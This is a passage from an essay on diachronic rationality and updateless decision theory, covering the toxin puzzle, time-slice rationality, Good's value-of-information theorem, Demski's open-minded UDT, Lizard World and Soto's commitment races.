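McClennen thinks this gives the later self an incentive to cooperate, because she knows that the earlier self would have had her jaw wired if it had expected her to give up, and she has been spared that. Piper adds that gratitude and relief can be powerful incentives. But by the time she has to diet, her jaw is free and she can choose between dieting, which is worth 3, and giving up, which is worth 5. If gratitude would make giving up feel worse by more than 2, she will diet, but a sophisticated chooser would have foreseen this and also left her jaw unwired. McClennen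 needs the stronger claim that she should diet even when giving up is still worth 5.

His argument also applies only when both selves gain from the plan. In the toxin puzzle below, and in Parfit's hitchhiker, the self that has to drink the toxin or pay the driver has already benefited from being willing to do so. But in counterfactual mugging, the self that sees heads loses 10 dollars under the plan and would have lost nothing without it. An agent that is resolute only when both selves gain would therefore refuse to pay Omega, while a UDT agent would pay.

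### Selves as separate people

Brian Hedden defends the view that a later self isn't rationally bound by an earlier self's plan. He argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, for the purposes of rationality, two selves of one person are related in the same way as two different people. What you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believed before, and your beliefs about your own past or future opinions play the same role as your beliefs about anyone else's.

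An earlier self's plan can still be evidence about what the later self should do. If the earlier self studied the options carefully, the later self may have good reason to think the plan is the best one, just as she would if a well-informed friend had recommended it. But if the later self already has all the evidence the plan was based on, the fact that she made the plan gives her no further evidence.

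Hedden supports this with puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine in New York scans a woman and destroys her body, while creating exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Hedden points out that we don't need to settle this to know what the duplicate in Los Angeles ought to believe, because only her present evidence matters. This argument about belief is less convincing when applied to plans. Many people think that whether you have to repay a debt or keep a promise depends on whether you are the person who borrowed the money or made the promise.

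Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, extends the view to action. One of his examples is Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young leftist who will inherit $100,000 at 60 and expects to be a rightist by then. He can sign a contract now that gives $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. Each self prefers to make its own donation whatever the other does, but the donations cancel out, so both selves would prefer making neither donation to making both.

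This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. When two prisoners each defect and both do badly, we don't have to conclude that either was irrational, and Hedden says the same about the two selves. On his view, we should assess the rationality of the decisions a person can make at a particular moment, not of the sequence they add up to. If the young man could settle both donations at once and knew it, he would be irrational not to do so, but if he can't, neither self has made a mistake.

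This view recommends the same acts as sophisticated choice in the diet case. The later self may give up the diet if her jaw is not wired shut, so the earlier self should have it wired. The view also holds that neither self is irrational, even though both would have preferred the diet.

Some critics think this leaves too little to connect a person's thinking over time. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Abelard Podgorski argues that some requirements apply to processes, such as a stretch of reasoning, and that Hedden's arguments don't apply to these. Justin Snedegar, in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017), argues that rationality must include at least one requirement that extends over time, to fill in the details of a partial plan. For example, someone who has decided to go to Paris ought eventually to choose between the train and the plane. But this requirement doesn't settle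 whether she should still go if she would now rather stay at home.

### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case in which making a plan is valuable and carrying it out is not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a billionaire offers you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You keep the money even if you never drink it. You may not arrange outside incentives to drink it or hire a hypnotist to implant the intention.

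Suppose the illness is as bad as losing 10,000 dollars. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth 990,000 dollars, which is far better than nothing. But this line of reasoning suggests that you will get nothing:

1. By the afternoon, the money is either in your account or not, so drinking would only make you ill. You will have no reason to drink.
2. You can work this out tonight, so you are confident that you won't drink.
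3. You can't intend to do something that you are confident you won't do.
4. So at midnight you won't have the intention, and the billionaire won't pay.

Gauthier and McClennen reject the first step. They think a rational person deliberates in the way that serves her best overall. If she sticks to plans she did well to adopt, she can form the intention to drink and get the million, and they hold that rationality then requires her to drink. Many people find this conclusion absurd.

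The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less principled way to get the money. Someone with a superstitious fear of being jinxed if she took the million and then didn't drink would expect to drink, so she could sincerely intend to. But her superstition helps only because it gives her afternoon self a reason to drink, even if a bad one, so the case is not a counterexample to the idea that an intention requires some expectation of acting on it.

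The toxin puzzle suggests that you may not be able to influence a later self merely by making a plan, because you may be unable to make the plan sincerely if you expect your later self to ignore it. You could still write down "drink the toxin", but the billionaire pays only for the intention to drink it. A CDT agent that could rewrite itself before midnight into one that keeps to its plans would have a strict incentive to do so, because the change would cause it to have the intention and so receive the money.

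### Plans that prevent regret

Michael Bratman defends a more modest role for plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. This helps when an agent can't rank its options. Abraham, for instance, may be unable to say whether obeying God is better or worse than saving his son Isaac. If he sets out to sacrifice Isaac but turns back at the foot of the mountain, he will have damaged his son's trust for nothing, and would have done better to stay home. He would avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

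Bratman also asks the agent to consider whether it will regret changing the plan. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man wears a device that applies an electric current to him, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so one more step always looks worthwhile. At the highest settings he would be in agony and would rather have stayed at 0 without the money. Suppose he plans to stop at setting 10. If he revises the plan whenever another step looks attractive, he will end up regretting it, so on Bratman's view he should stop at 10.

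Someone who has received the million and doesn't drink the toxin will have nothing to regret the next day, since she will be rich and healthy. Concern about regret therefore supports the self-torturer's plan but not her plan to drink it.

But even the self-torturer may not need a plan. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that people in his position only have to stop at some acceptable point, whether or not they chose it in advance. On their view, he has a reason to stop because he wants to avoid agony, and he would have that reason even without a plan.

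In more recent work, Bratman suggests that when rationality calls for sticking to a plan against one's preferences, there may be rational pressure to change the preferences. If the dieter changed hers, she would carry out her plan because she now preferred to.

### Intending is not binding

DiGiovanni uses time-slice rationality to argue against updateless decision theory. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent might intend, before seeing the boxes, to take only the one with the million. DiGiovanni asks why the self that later sees both boxes should care about that intention. On this view, your intention has no more authority over your later self than your declared support for a social norm has over other people.

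The earlier self may be able to make the later self take one box, not just intend that it will. If so, it should, provided that this will affect the prediction. But an agent that judges everything from its present point of view can work that out too. DiGiovanni concludes that an earlier self doesn't need updateless decision theory if it can bind the later one, and gains nothing by intending if it can't.

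One objection is that people often get their later selves to do unwelcome things, as when someone resolves to go to the gym and then goes. DiGiovanni replies that such resolutions usually make the action less unpleasant when the time comes. Once you have made the effort to get ready, turning back would be a little annoying. If you have promised to keep a friend's secret, telling it will trouble your conscience. It is harder to imagine working yourself up so much that, looking at the money inside both boxes, you would feel worse about taking both than about taking only one.

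The two selves also share the same values, and both would like the agent to have the million. But the later self can already see whether the million is there, and leaving the other box behind won't make it more likely to be there. Defenders of UDT answer that the later self is choosing a policy, and that taking one box is the most profitable policy. DiGiovanni objects that it is most profitable only when judged from the prior, under which the boxes' contents are uncertain, so the answer assumes the updateless view it is meant to support. A defender of UDT could reply that judging the choice from the later self's point of view also assumes the view it is meant to support. DiGiovanni's objection is therefore a challenge to explain why a self should count as winning by any standard other than its own.

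This conclusion still leaves UDT one important use. DiGiovanni agrees that it might be reasonable to convince yourself of updatelessness in advance, since this could bind your later self. But this reason applies only if an earlier self would have wanted the change. People have also used updatelessness to defend views about what to infer from one's own existence, and there may never have been an earlier self with an interest in those views. DiGiovanni also worries that people overestimate how much their intentions bind them. They may give up real benefits to honour a "commitment" that never influenced anyone's prediction, because they could always have decided otherwise.

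This argument doesn't commit anyone to CDT. An EDT agent can judge its choice entirely by its present evidence and still take one box when it can't see whether the million is there.

### Why not simply pay?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a problem for this view in a passage DiGiovanni quotes. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller in the desert might gladly set up a bomb that would blow off her arm if she reached the city and didn't pay the driver. Carlsmith asks why she doesn't skip the expensive bomb and "just, you know, pay in the city".

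Suppose the bomb costs 200 dollars, the driver judges her perfectly, and the other figures are as before. If she sets the bomb and then pays, she ends up with 1,000,000 − 1,000 − 200 = 998,800 dollars. If she were someone who would pay without the bomb, she would end up with 999,000. It looks foolish to spend 200 dollars to make yourself do something you could do anyway.

DiGiovanni answers with another story. Your mother wants you to survive as much as you do. She meets you in the city with the driver, a frail and harmless man who demands that she burn 5 dollars. You are already safe, so it would be odd to ask why she doesn't just burn the money. The self that has reached the city is supposed to be in the same position as the mother.

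The story omits the driver's forecast, the feature that makes the original case difficult. If the driver instead rescued only people whose mothers would burn the money, you would want, while in the desert, your mother to be someone who would burn it. She still couldn't affect your rescue by the time she met the driver, so DiGiovanni can give the same answer. But anyone who thinks the traveller should pay will probably think the mother should burn the money in this version, so the comparison is unlikely to change their mind.

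A more direct answer to Carlsmith is that the traveller can't pay in the city while she is in the desert. There, she can only influence the later self who decides whether to pay. If that self would refuse, she can choose only between 998,800 dollars with the bomb and nothing without it. She can get 999,000 dollars only if her later self would pay anyway. She loses the other 200 dollars because she isn't resolute, and if she could make herself resolute for less, she would.

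Meacham distinguishes between agents that can bind themselves because they have extra options, such as the bomb, and agents that can do so because they have extra willpower and always carry out their plans. Willpower doesn't help an agent that always follows standard decision theory. If its plan accords with the theory at every step, it would have done the same things without the willpower, and if the plan violates the theory at some step, it won't carry the plan out. A CDT or EDT traveller therefore can't become resolute without giving up her decision rule. For her, becoming resolute, which Carlsmith presents as an easy alternative to binding, would be self-modification.

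### Bad results without bad choices

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that when an agent suffers a loss because she can't bind herself, as when a traveller dies in the desert, the loss needn't count against either her or her decision theory. Their main case is Satan's Apple, in which Eve gains by taking each piece but is thrown out of Eden if she takes infinitely many.

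Announcing a plan doesn't help her. Suppose she declares that she will take the first million pieces and then stop. After the millionth, she can still change her mind, and taking one more piece is better than stopping. She gets into trouble even though her values never change and she makes no mistake about any single piece.

To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues hand Eve's decisions to infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 knows that he can't influence the others, so he should tell her to take piece 37, and the rest should reason the same way. Together they ruin her, but it is hard to say which of them made a mistake. (An EDT adviser who thought the others were like him might refuse his piece, because this would be evidence that they were refusing theirs. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal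 decision theorists, reject this reasoning.) They conclude that such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

They do think that intentions can matter. Fred has to say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. If he could form an intention at the start that would make him more likely to keep saying "1", he would be irrational not to form it. But if he formed it and then said "0" every time, none of those decisions would be irrational. The intention is valuable because of what it causes, and it doesn't oblige him to do anything later. Fred's intention is also easier to keep than Eve's plan, because he never gains anything by abandoning it.

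Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, so her success doesn't justify doing badly when she can't bind herself. He compares this defence to an argument about a man who must go to Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there. Under CDT, as soon as the man settles on one city, the other looks safer. Some defenders of CDT point out that he could do better by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict, which would give him a 50% chance of survival. But this doesn't tell us whether CDT advises him well when he has no such coin.

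Meacham accepts a weaker principle. If no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result isn't a mark against any particular rule. But he thinks some rules can avoid it, and he constructs one that he calls cohesive decision theory. It scores each complete strategy from the agent's starting point:

value of a strategy = Σ P_initial(outcome if the agent follows it) × U_initial(outcome)

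The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. When there is no best strategy, as in Eve's case, one that comes close enough will do. So the agent does what it would have bound itself to do, without having to bind itself. Eve may stop after a large number of pieces. Under the evidential version of the rule, an agent takes one box even when both are transparent. The rule closely resembles UDT 1.1.

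The rule also has an awkward consequence, which Meacham acknowledges. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the rule requires her to go, as if her later self will follow that strategy. This is dangerous because she will probably drink. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home.

Philosophers often call a set of preferences irrational because it makes someone a money pump, a person who accepts a series of trades that are sure to leave her worse off. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Paul Bartha, John Barker and Alan Hájek point out that agents in cases like Eve's can also be money-pumped, though nothing seems wrong with their preferences. They conclude that if binding and the other proposed solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

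### What each side has to give up

The dispute comes down to three claims, each of them plausible:

1. A rational self does what is best by its own present evidence and aims.
2. Rational selves that understand their situation don't end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached together.
3. Making a plan doesn't by itself change the later self's evidence, aims or payoffs.

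The claims can't all be true in the dieter's case. The first and third imply that the later self would give up the diet, so the earlier self has her jaw wired and they get 4 and 1. The second implies that this can't happen to rational selves, because they could have had 5 and 3.

McClennen and Gauthier give up the first claim, so they must accept that it can be rational to drink a toxin for no further benefit. Hedden, DiGiovanni, and Arntzenius and colleagues give up the second, so they must accept that a person can foresee a disaster and walk into it without ever making an irrational choice. Bratman's later suggestion challenges the third claim, but it helps only if the later self's preferences really change.

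Supporters of UDT also reject the first claim, because they think a self should judge its choices from the prior rather than from its present evidence. But this doesn't settle the dieter's case, where the two selves disagree about what they want. Under Meacham's formula, the later self should diet, because the formula uses her initial utilities. He also offers a version that uses her present utilities, under which she should give up the diet.

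None of these arguments is enough to make a plan effective. Even if McClennen is right that the later self ought to diet, the earlier self still has to predict whether she will. If the later self follows CDT or EDT, she will read the plan and give up the diet anyway, so the earlier self will do better to call the dentist.

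## Should an earlier self fix the plan when the later self will know more?

A dieter who has her jaw wired shut can't give up her diet, but she also can't eat normally if her doctor finds next week that she is dangerously underweight. The later self usually knows more than the earlier one, because it has seen more and had longer to think, and binding it can prevent it from acting on that knowledge.

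### What waiting is worth

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) gives an example with two investments. A bond is worth 1 for certain. A stock has a 2/3 chance of being worth 3, and otherwise loses 4, so it is worth 2/3 on average. An agent that has to choose now buys the bond. If it can wait until it knows how the stock will do, it buys the stock when the news is good and the bond when the news is bad:

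2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/3

Waiting is therefore worth 4/3 more than choosing now. To see why waiting never does worse in cases like this, let N(a) be the value of settling on act a now, and L(a) the value the later self will assign to a once it has learned more. The earlier self doesn't know L(a), but it can calculate the expected value, E[L(a)].

1. Whatever the later self learns, its favourite act scores at least as high as any particular act a. So max L ≥ L(a).
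2. This holds in every case, so it also holds on average: E[max L] ≥ E[L(a)].
3. Suppose that settling on a now is worth no more than the earlier self expects a to be worth later: N(a) ≤ E[L(a)].
4. Then E[max L] ≥ N(a) for every act, including the one that looks best now. So E[max L] ≥ max N.

An agent can expect to do at least as well by leaving a choice to a later self who shares its goals and will know more as by fixing the choice now. The two options are equally good if nothing the later self could learn would change the choice. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this result in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. The same reasoning covers an agent that learns by calculating, as long as its present estimates match the average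 of its later ones. A logical inductor's estimates eventually meet this condition approximately.

### When deciding now has an advantage of its own

The third step can fail in two ways. One is that other people treat the agent better if it has already decided. Suppose a broker pays a bonus to anyone who chooses an investment before the news comes out. The agent should still wait if the bonus is less than 4/3, but should buy the bond at once if it is more. An opponent who responds only to visible commitments, like the raider who considered stealing the grain, also rewards deciding early.

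The other is that the later self will predictably misjudge its options. Suppose it misreads the news with probability e, whether the news is good or bad, but always believes what it has read. Waiting is then worth 7/3 − 3e. This is less than the bond's value of 1 if e is above 4/9, so a later self that misreads the news half the time should not get to choose. (If it knew how unreliable it was, it would ignore the news and buy the bond, and waiting would do no harm.)

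*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* says the theorem's conclusion is "clearly false" without its presuppositions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists act-state independence as one of them, meaning that the agent's act doesn't change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. This condition often fails in games against other agents, where extra information can lower expected utility.

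The case for waiting to decide also fails when someone predicts the agent's choice. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that updates loses an expected 45 dollars by waiting until after the coin toss to decide. A UDT agent loses nothing by waiting, but only because it keeps relying on its prior, so the prior has to be good.

### Lizard World

Demski defends a compromise between updating and not updating in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), and uses an absurd example to show how a prior can go wrong. An agent starts out believing it has a 50% chance of finding itself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updating agent would.

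Suppose the agent expects to play Omega's game if it is on Earth, and call the lizards' reward R. With q as the prior probability of Lizard World, refusing to pay Omega is the better policy if:

q × R > (1 − q) × 45

If q is 50%, any reward above 45 dollars is enough. If q is one in ten thousand, the reward has to be about 450,000 dollars, but an agent can imagine lizards that rich. Even if the agent lives on Earth for years and becomes certain that there are no lizards, it will still refuse to pay Omega, because its prior hasn't changed.

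An agent that doesn't yet know what kind of world it is in needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds. Narrowing the prior to leave out the lizards could therefore make it harder for the agent to learn. An agent that hasn't had time to reason, such as a new logical inductor, is in an even worse position, because its whole prior may be nonsense.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* also warns about bad priors: an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. The essay suggests using EDT to choose a policy based on everything the agent currently knows. It admits that this only moves the problem, because an EDT agent that can rewrite itself might do so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. Such an agent may at least do a lot of mathematics before concluding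 that it should rewrite itself.

Demski suspects that a UDT agent with a broad prior would also rewrite itself out of ignorance. Theorem 1, which appeared the following year, suggests that a UDT 1.1 agent would not rewrite itself if it thinks the lizards care only about what it would do. Refusing to pay Omega is already the best policy under that agent's prior, so it has no reason to rewrite itself and can go on acting on nonsensical beliefs.

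### Ten heads in a row

A UDT agent can still use what it learns, as it did with Dai's urn. Demski and colleagues explore when it will do so in a version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin. Every possible bias is equally likely, and Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. The stakes are again 10 dollars on heads and 100 on tails.

In Version A, Omega pays on tails if the agent would have paid on heads after seeing the same demonstration. If the demonstration leaves the agent with a probability p that the final toss will be heads, a policy of paying in that situation is worth:

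100 × (1 − p) − 10 × p

This is positive if p is less than 10/11, so the agent estimates the bias from the demonstration and pays only if heads is less likely than that.

In Version B, Omega considers every demonstration the agent might have seen and adds up the probabilities of those after which the agent would pay. If the coin lands tails, Omega pays out the 100 dollars with probability equal to that sum.

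Suppose the demonstration consists of ten tosses that all land heads. The agent should then assign a probability of 11/12 to another head, which is just above the threshold. We can compare always paying with a policy that refuses only after ten heads. Under the prior, the chance of ten heads in a row is 1/11, and the chance of eleven is 1/12.

| Effect of refusing after ten heads | Version A | Version B |
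|---|---|---|
| Average saving when the final toss is heads | 10 × 1/12 = $0.83 | 10 × 1/12 = $0.83 |
| Average loss when the final toss is tails | 100 × (1/11 − 1/12) = $0.76 | 0.5 × 100 × 1/11 = $4.55 |

The exception is worth making in Version A but not in Version B. In Version A, it affects only the cases that begin with ten heads, so the agent can ignore the other demonstrations. In Version B, it lowers the chance of a prize after every demonstration, so the agent pays regardless of what it has seen. Both agents calculate from the same prior, but the agent in Version A behaves as if it had updated because Omega updates too.

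A UDT agent acts as if it had updated on an observation when its response has a negligible effect on how likely the other possibilities are and how well things go in them. Wei Dai reached a similar conclusion in *Why (and Why Not) Bayesian Updating* (2009), drawing on axioms by the economist Paolo Ghirardato. Counterfactual mugging violates one of these axioms, which requires that once an agent learns that an event has occurred, its preferences don't depend on what its plans would have done had the event not occurred.

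The agent in Lizard World also uses its evidence wherever it thinks the cases are separate. If it sees rain on Earth, it will take an umbrella, unless it thinks the lizards object to umbrellas. It goes wrong because its prior falsely connects what it does on Earth with what it gets elsewhere.

### Whose beliefs should decide?

If an agent has learned things at several points in its life, we could ask which of its selves should have the final say. UDT 1.01, a variant of UDT, gives different answers for different effects of an act. For effects on the future, the agent uses its present beliefs. For effects on the past, such as a forecast that someone made last week, it uses the beliefs of the past self that thought the present decision was affecting it. For effects on other ways things might have gone, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that didn't yet know which way they would go. (The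 calculation also includes a correction for cases where committing early has an advantage that the later self would overlook.)

For effects on the past or on other possibilities, the agent defers to the latest self that could still have committed it to an action and hadn't yet seen the effects. The alternatives all have problems:

- A self in another possible history has no power to commit this one, and there may be no fact about what it would believe. It is hard to say what anyone would think if the digits of pi were different.
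- A future self may know more, but its beliefs aren't available yet.
- A past self from after the effects would say that the matter is already settled.
- A much earlier self would rather wait, because it could learn more and still commit later.

Suppose the agent in the biased-coin game hears the rules on Monday, watches the demonstration on Tuesday, and learns the result of the final toss on Wednesday. In Version A, the response to Omega's request matters for what happens if the final toss lands tails. The latest self that could commit without knowing that result is Tuesday's, after the demonstration, and it would refuse if it had seen ten heads. In Version B, the response also matters for what happens if the demonstration turns out differently. The latest self that didn't know how the demonstration would turn out is Monday's, and it would pay. So the rule gives the right answer in both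 versions.

An agent can still respond to surprises if it adds up all the effects of keeping or breaking a commitment instead of treating its old commitments as absolute. If an earlier self made a promise that seemed worth keeping even if someone would die as a result, the later self may still break it to save the world.

The rule may not help much with Lizard World, because the latest self that didn't know whether it was on Earth could be the newborn self, whose beliefs caused the trouble.

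### Facing facts eventually

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers a different remedy, which is to let every fact count eventually. Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another 100 dollars because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent 10,000 dollars in every week for which it predicted that the agent would hand over the 100. If the first payment was worth making, so is every later one, and a UDT agent pays forever. After a couple of years, many people would feel they were throwing money away for the sake of a world that doesn't exist.

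Under what Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent still follows UDT, but it judges its choices from a prior that slowly catches up with what it has observed. For example, it could use the beliefs it would have if it had updated on everything up to a year ago. It would then pay Omega for a year and stop. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying, because its prior would not yet include the latest toss. It would also stop worrying about the lizards after a year on Earth.

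But an agent like this has an incentive to rewrite itself. Before the single toss, each extra week of payments is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars to it, and it knows that its later selves will stop paying after a year. Demski's proposal shows that a UDT agent can refuse to learn and that forcing it to learn makes it less stable, but Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

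Demski also considers the objection that an agent must trust its own prior, since it believes nothing describes the world better. Demski replies that this is true only of beliefs the agent can already write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same about her own beliefs next year. We also may not know exactly what our prior is or which one we should use. If we are still working that out, it makes sense to change the prior as we learn more about it.

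### Possibilities that nobody considered

The earlier self may also be unaware of some possibilities. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) examines an agent that commits to a plan and then thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. Ordinary updating doesn't cover this case, because it only changes the probabilities of possibilities the agent already had in mind.

One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first and can perfectly predict how she will respond. Alice gets 0 if she dares and her opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and her opponent dares, and −10 if both dare. Her best plan is to dare whatever her opponent does, because her opponent will foresee this and swerve.

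The predictor then dares. Alice had thought this impossible, and it now occurs to her that some predictors are crazy and dare whatever she is going to do. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and follows the plan that would have been best with that prior. If the probability is more than 10%, she swerves. With a probability of 50%, the two approaches compare like this:

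| | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded Alice | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded Alice | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Open-minded Alice does worse against the normal predictor, which can exploit her because it knows that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that revises its plan only if doing so wouldn't let anyone exploit it. In this game, that agent always dares, so it crashes into crazy predictors. They show that no approach can both always avoid exploitation and always follow the plan that looks best from the revised prior. They prefer the open-minded agent, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

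An open-minded agent might still want to rewrite itself as a closed-minded one. Macé and colleagues think it would want this only if at least one of three conditions holds: staying open-minded takes more computation, staying open-minded could lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't endorse now, or others respond differently to closed-minded agents. For instance, an opponent may find a fixed plan easier to simulate, which makes the plan a more effective threat.

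The term has since broadened. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a wiki page that Demski edited in May 2026, applies it to approaches that allow some changes in the probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

### Does an updateless agent have to fear information?

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless agents, doubts that any of these compromises can avoid a basic trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can respond better to its situation, but it can no longer coordinate with the selves that would have learned something else.

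In the version of Omega's game that uses a digit of pi, suppose the agent can sign a binding contract to pay if the digit is even. Before the agent calculates the digit, signing is worth 45 dollars. If it knows that the digit is even, it refuses, because signing would only lose it 10 dollars. If it knows that the digit is odd, it gets nothing, because Omega can tell that it would have refused had the digit been even. An agent that updates is therefore better off not calculating the digit, even though knowing it might be useful for something else.

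If the agent knew exactly what else the digit was good for, it could have both benefits. Soto's example is a quiz show that might ask for the digit. The agent could plan to calculate it on the show, answer, and then forget it. But an agent usually can't list in advance all the situations in which a piece of knowledge will help or hurt.

Soto argues that if an agent learned everything and then decided which information to use, other agents could still exploit it in the same way, because the decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned. If the decision didn't depend on what the agent had learned, the agent would be following a plan fixed in advance. In his view, the only agent that never wants to commit itself to anything is one that fixed its whole policy at the start, and that agent can never correct its early mistakes.

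The danger is greatest when two agents both hurry to commit. In Chicken, if waiting means the other driver dares and you swerve, waiting is worth −1. If you think there is a 95% chance that the other driver will swerve once you commit to daring, committing is worth 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5. So you may not want to think any longer, in case you learn something that makes you back down. But if the other driver reasons the same way, you both commit and get −10.

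Yudkowsky answered that an updateless agent can still learn. It responds to information in the way its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant unless some perverse agent is punishing it for knowing something. In the game with the digit of pi, an updateless agent that calculates the digit and finds that it's even can still sign the contract, because signing looked best before the calculation.

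Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated in describing updateless agents as scared of learning. He said the issue is which information an agent lets its actions depend on. The agent has to decide this from its prior, and agents with different priors may make choices that clash. In Chicken, two drivers will crash if each has already decided from its prior to dare, whatever it learns about the other.

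Yudkowsky's reply shows that information doesn't have to lower the expected utility an updateless agent calculates from its prior, but not that the prior is any good. The remaining disagreement is about whether very intelligent agents would have priors that let them avoid such crashes. Soto thinks it unlikely that they could all reliably coordinate, but he thinks most deliberation is probably safe in practice.

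One reader suggested a compromise: agents should update on everything they calculate but not on what they observe. Such an agent would never see thinking longer as dangerous, and it would lose money only in games like the one with the digit of pi, which the reader expected to be rare. Soto replied that calculation and observation may not be clearly distinct, and that other agents might not respect the distinction.

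### Knowledge can't travel back

An earlier self has to decide whether to bind its later self without access to what the later self will learn, because messages can only be sent forward in time. In Version A of the biased-coin game, Monday's self would like to know what Tuesday's demonstration will show, but Tuesday's self can't tell it.

Monday's self can partly get around this by planning for everything Tuesday's self might see. It can leave a note telling Tuesday's self to pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11 and refuse otherwise. Monday's self doesn't have to predict the demonstration, because Tuesday's self will work out the probability after seeing it. With ten demonstration tosses, making Tuesday's self pay in every case would lose 8 cents on average compared with this conditional plan.

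Alice can't write a conditional plan of this kind for crazy predictors, because she hasn't thought of them. The best she can do is leave a general instruction: dare, but if you think of a kind of opponent I missed, work out what I should have planned and do that. Her later self then decides what the instruction means in a situation Alice never imagined. If a normal predictor also reads the instruction, it will know that it can make her swerve by daring.
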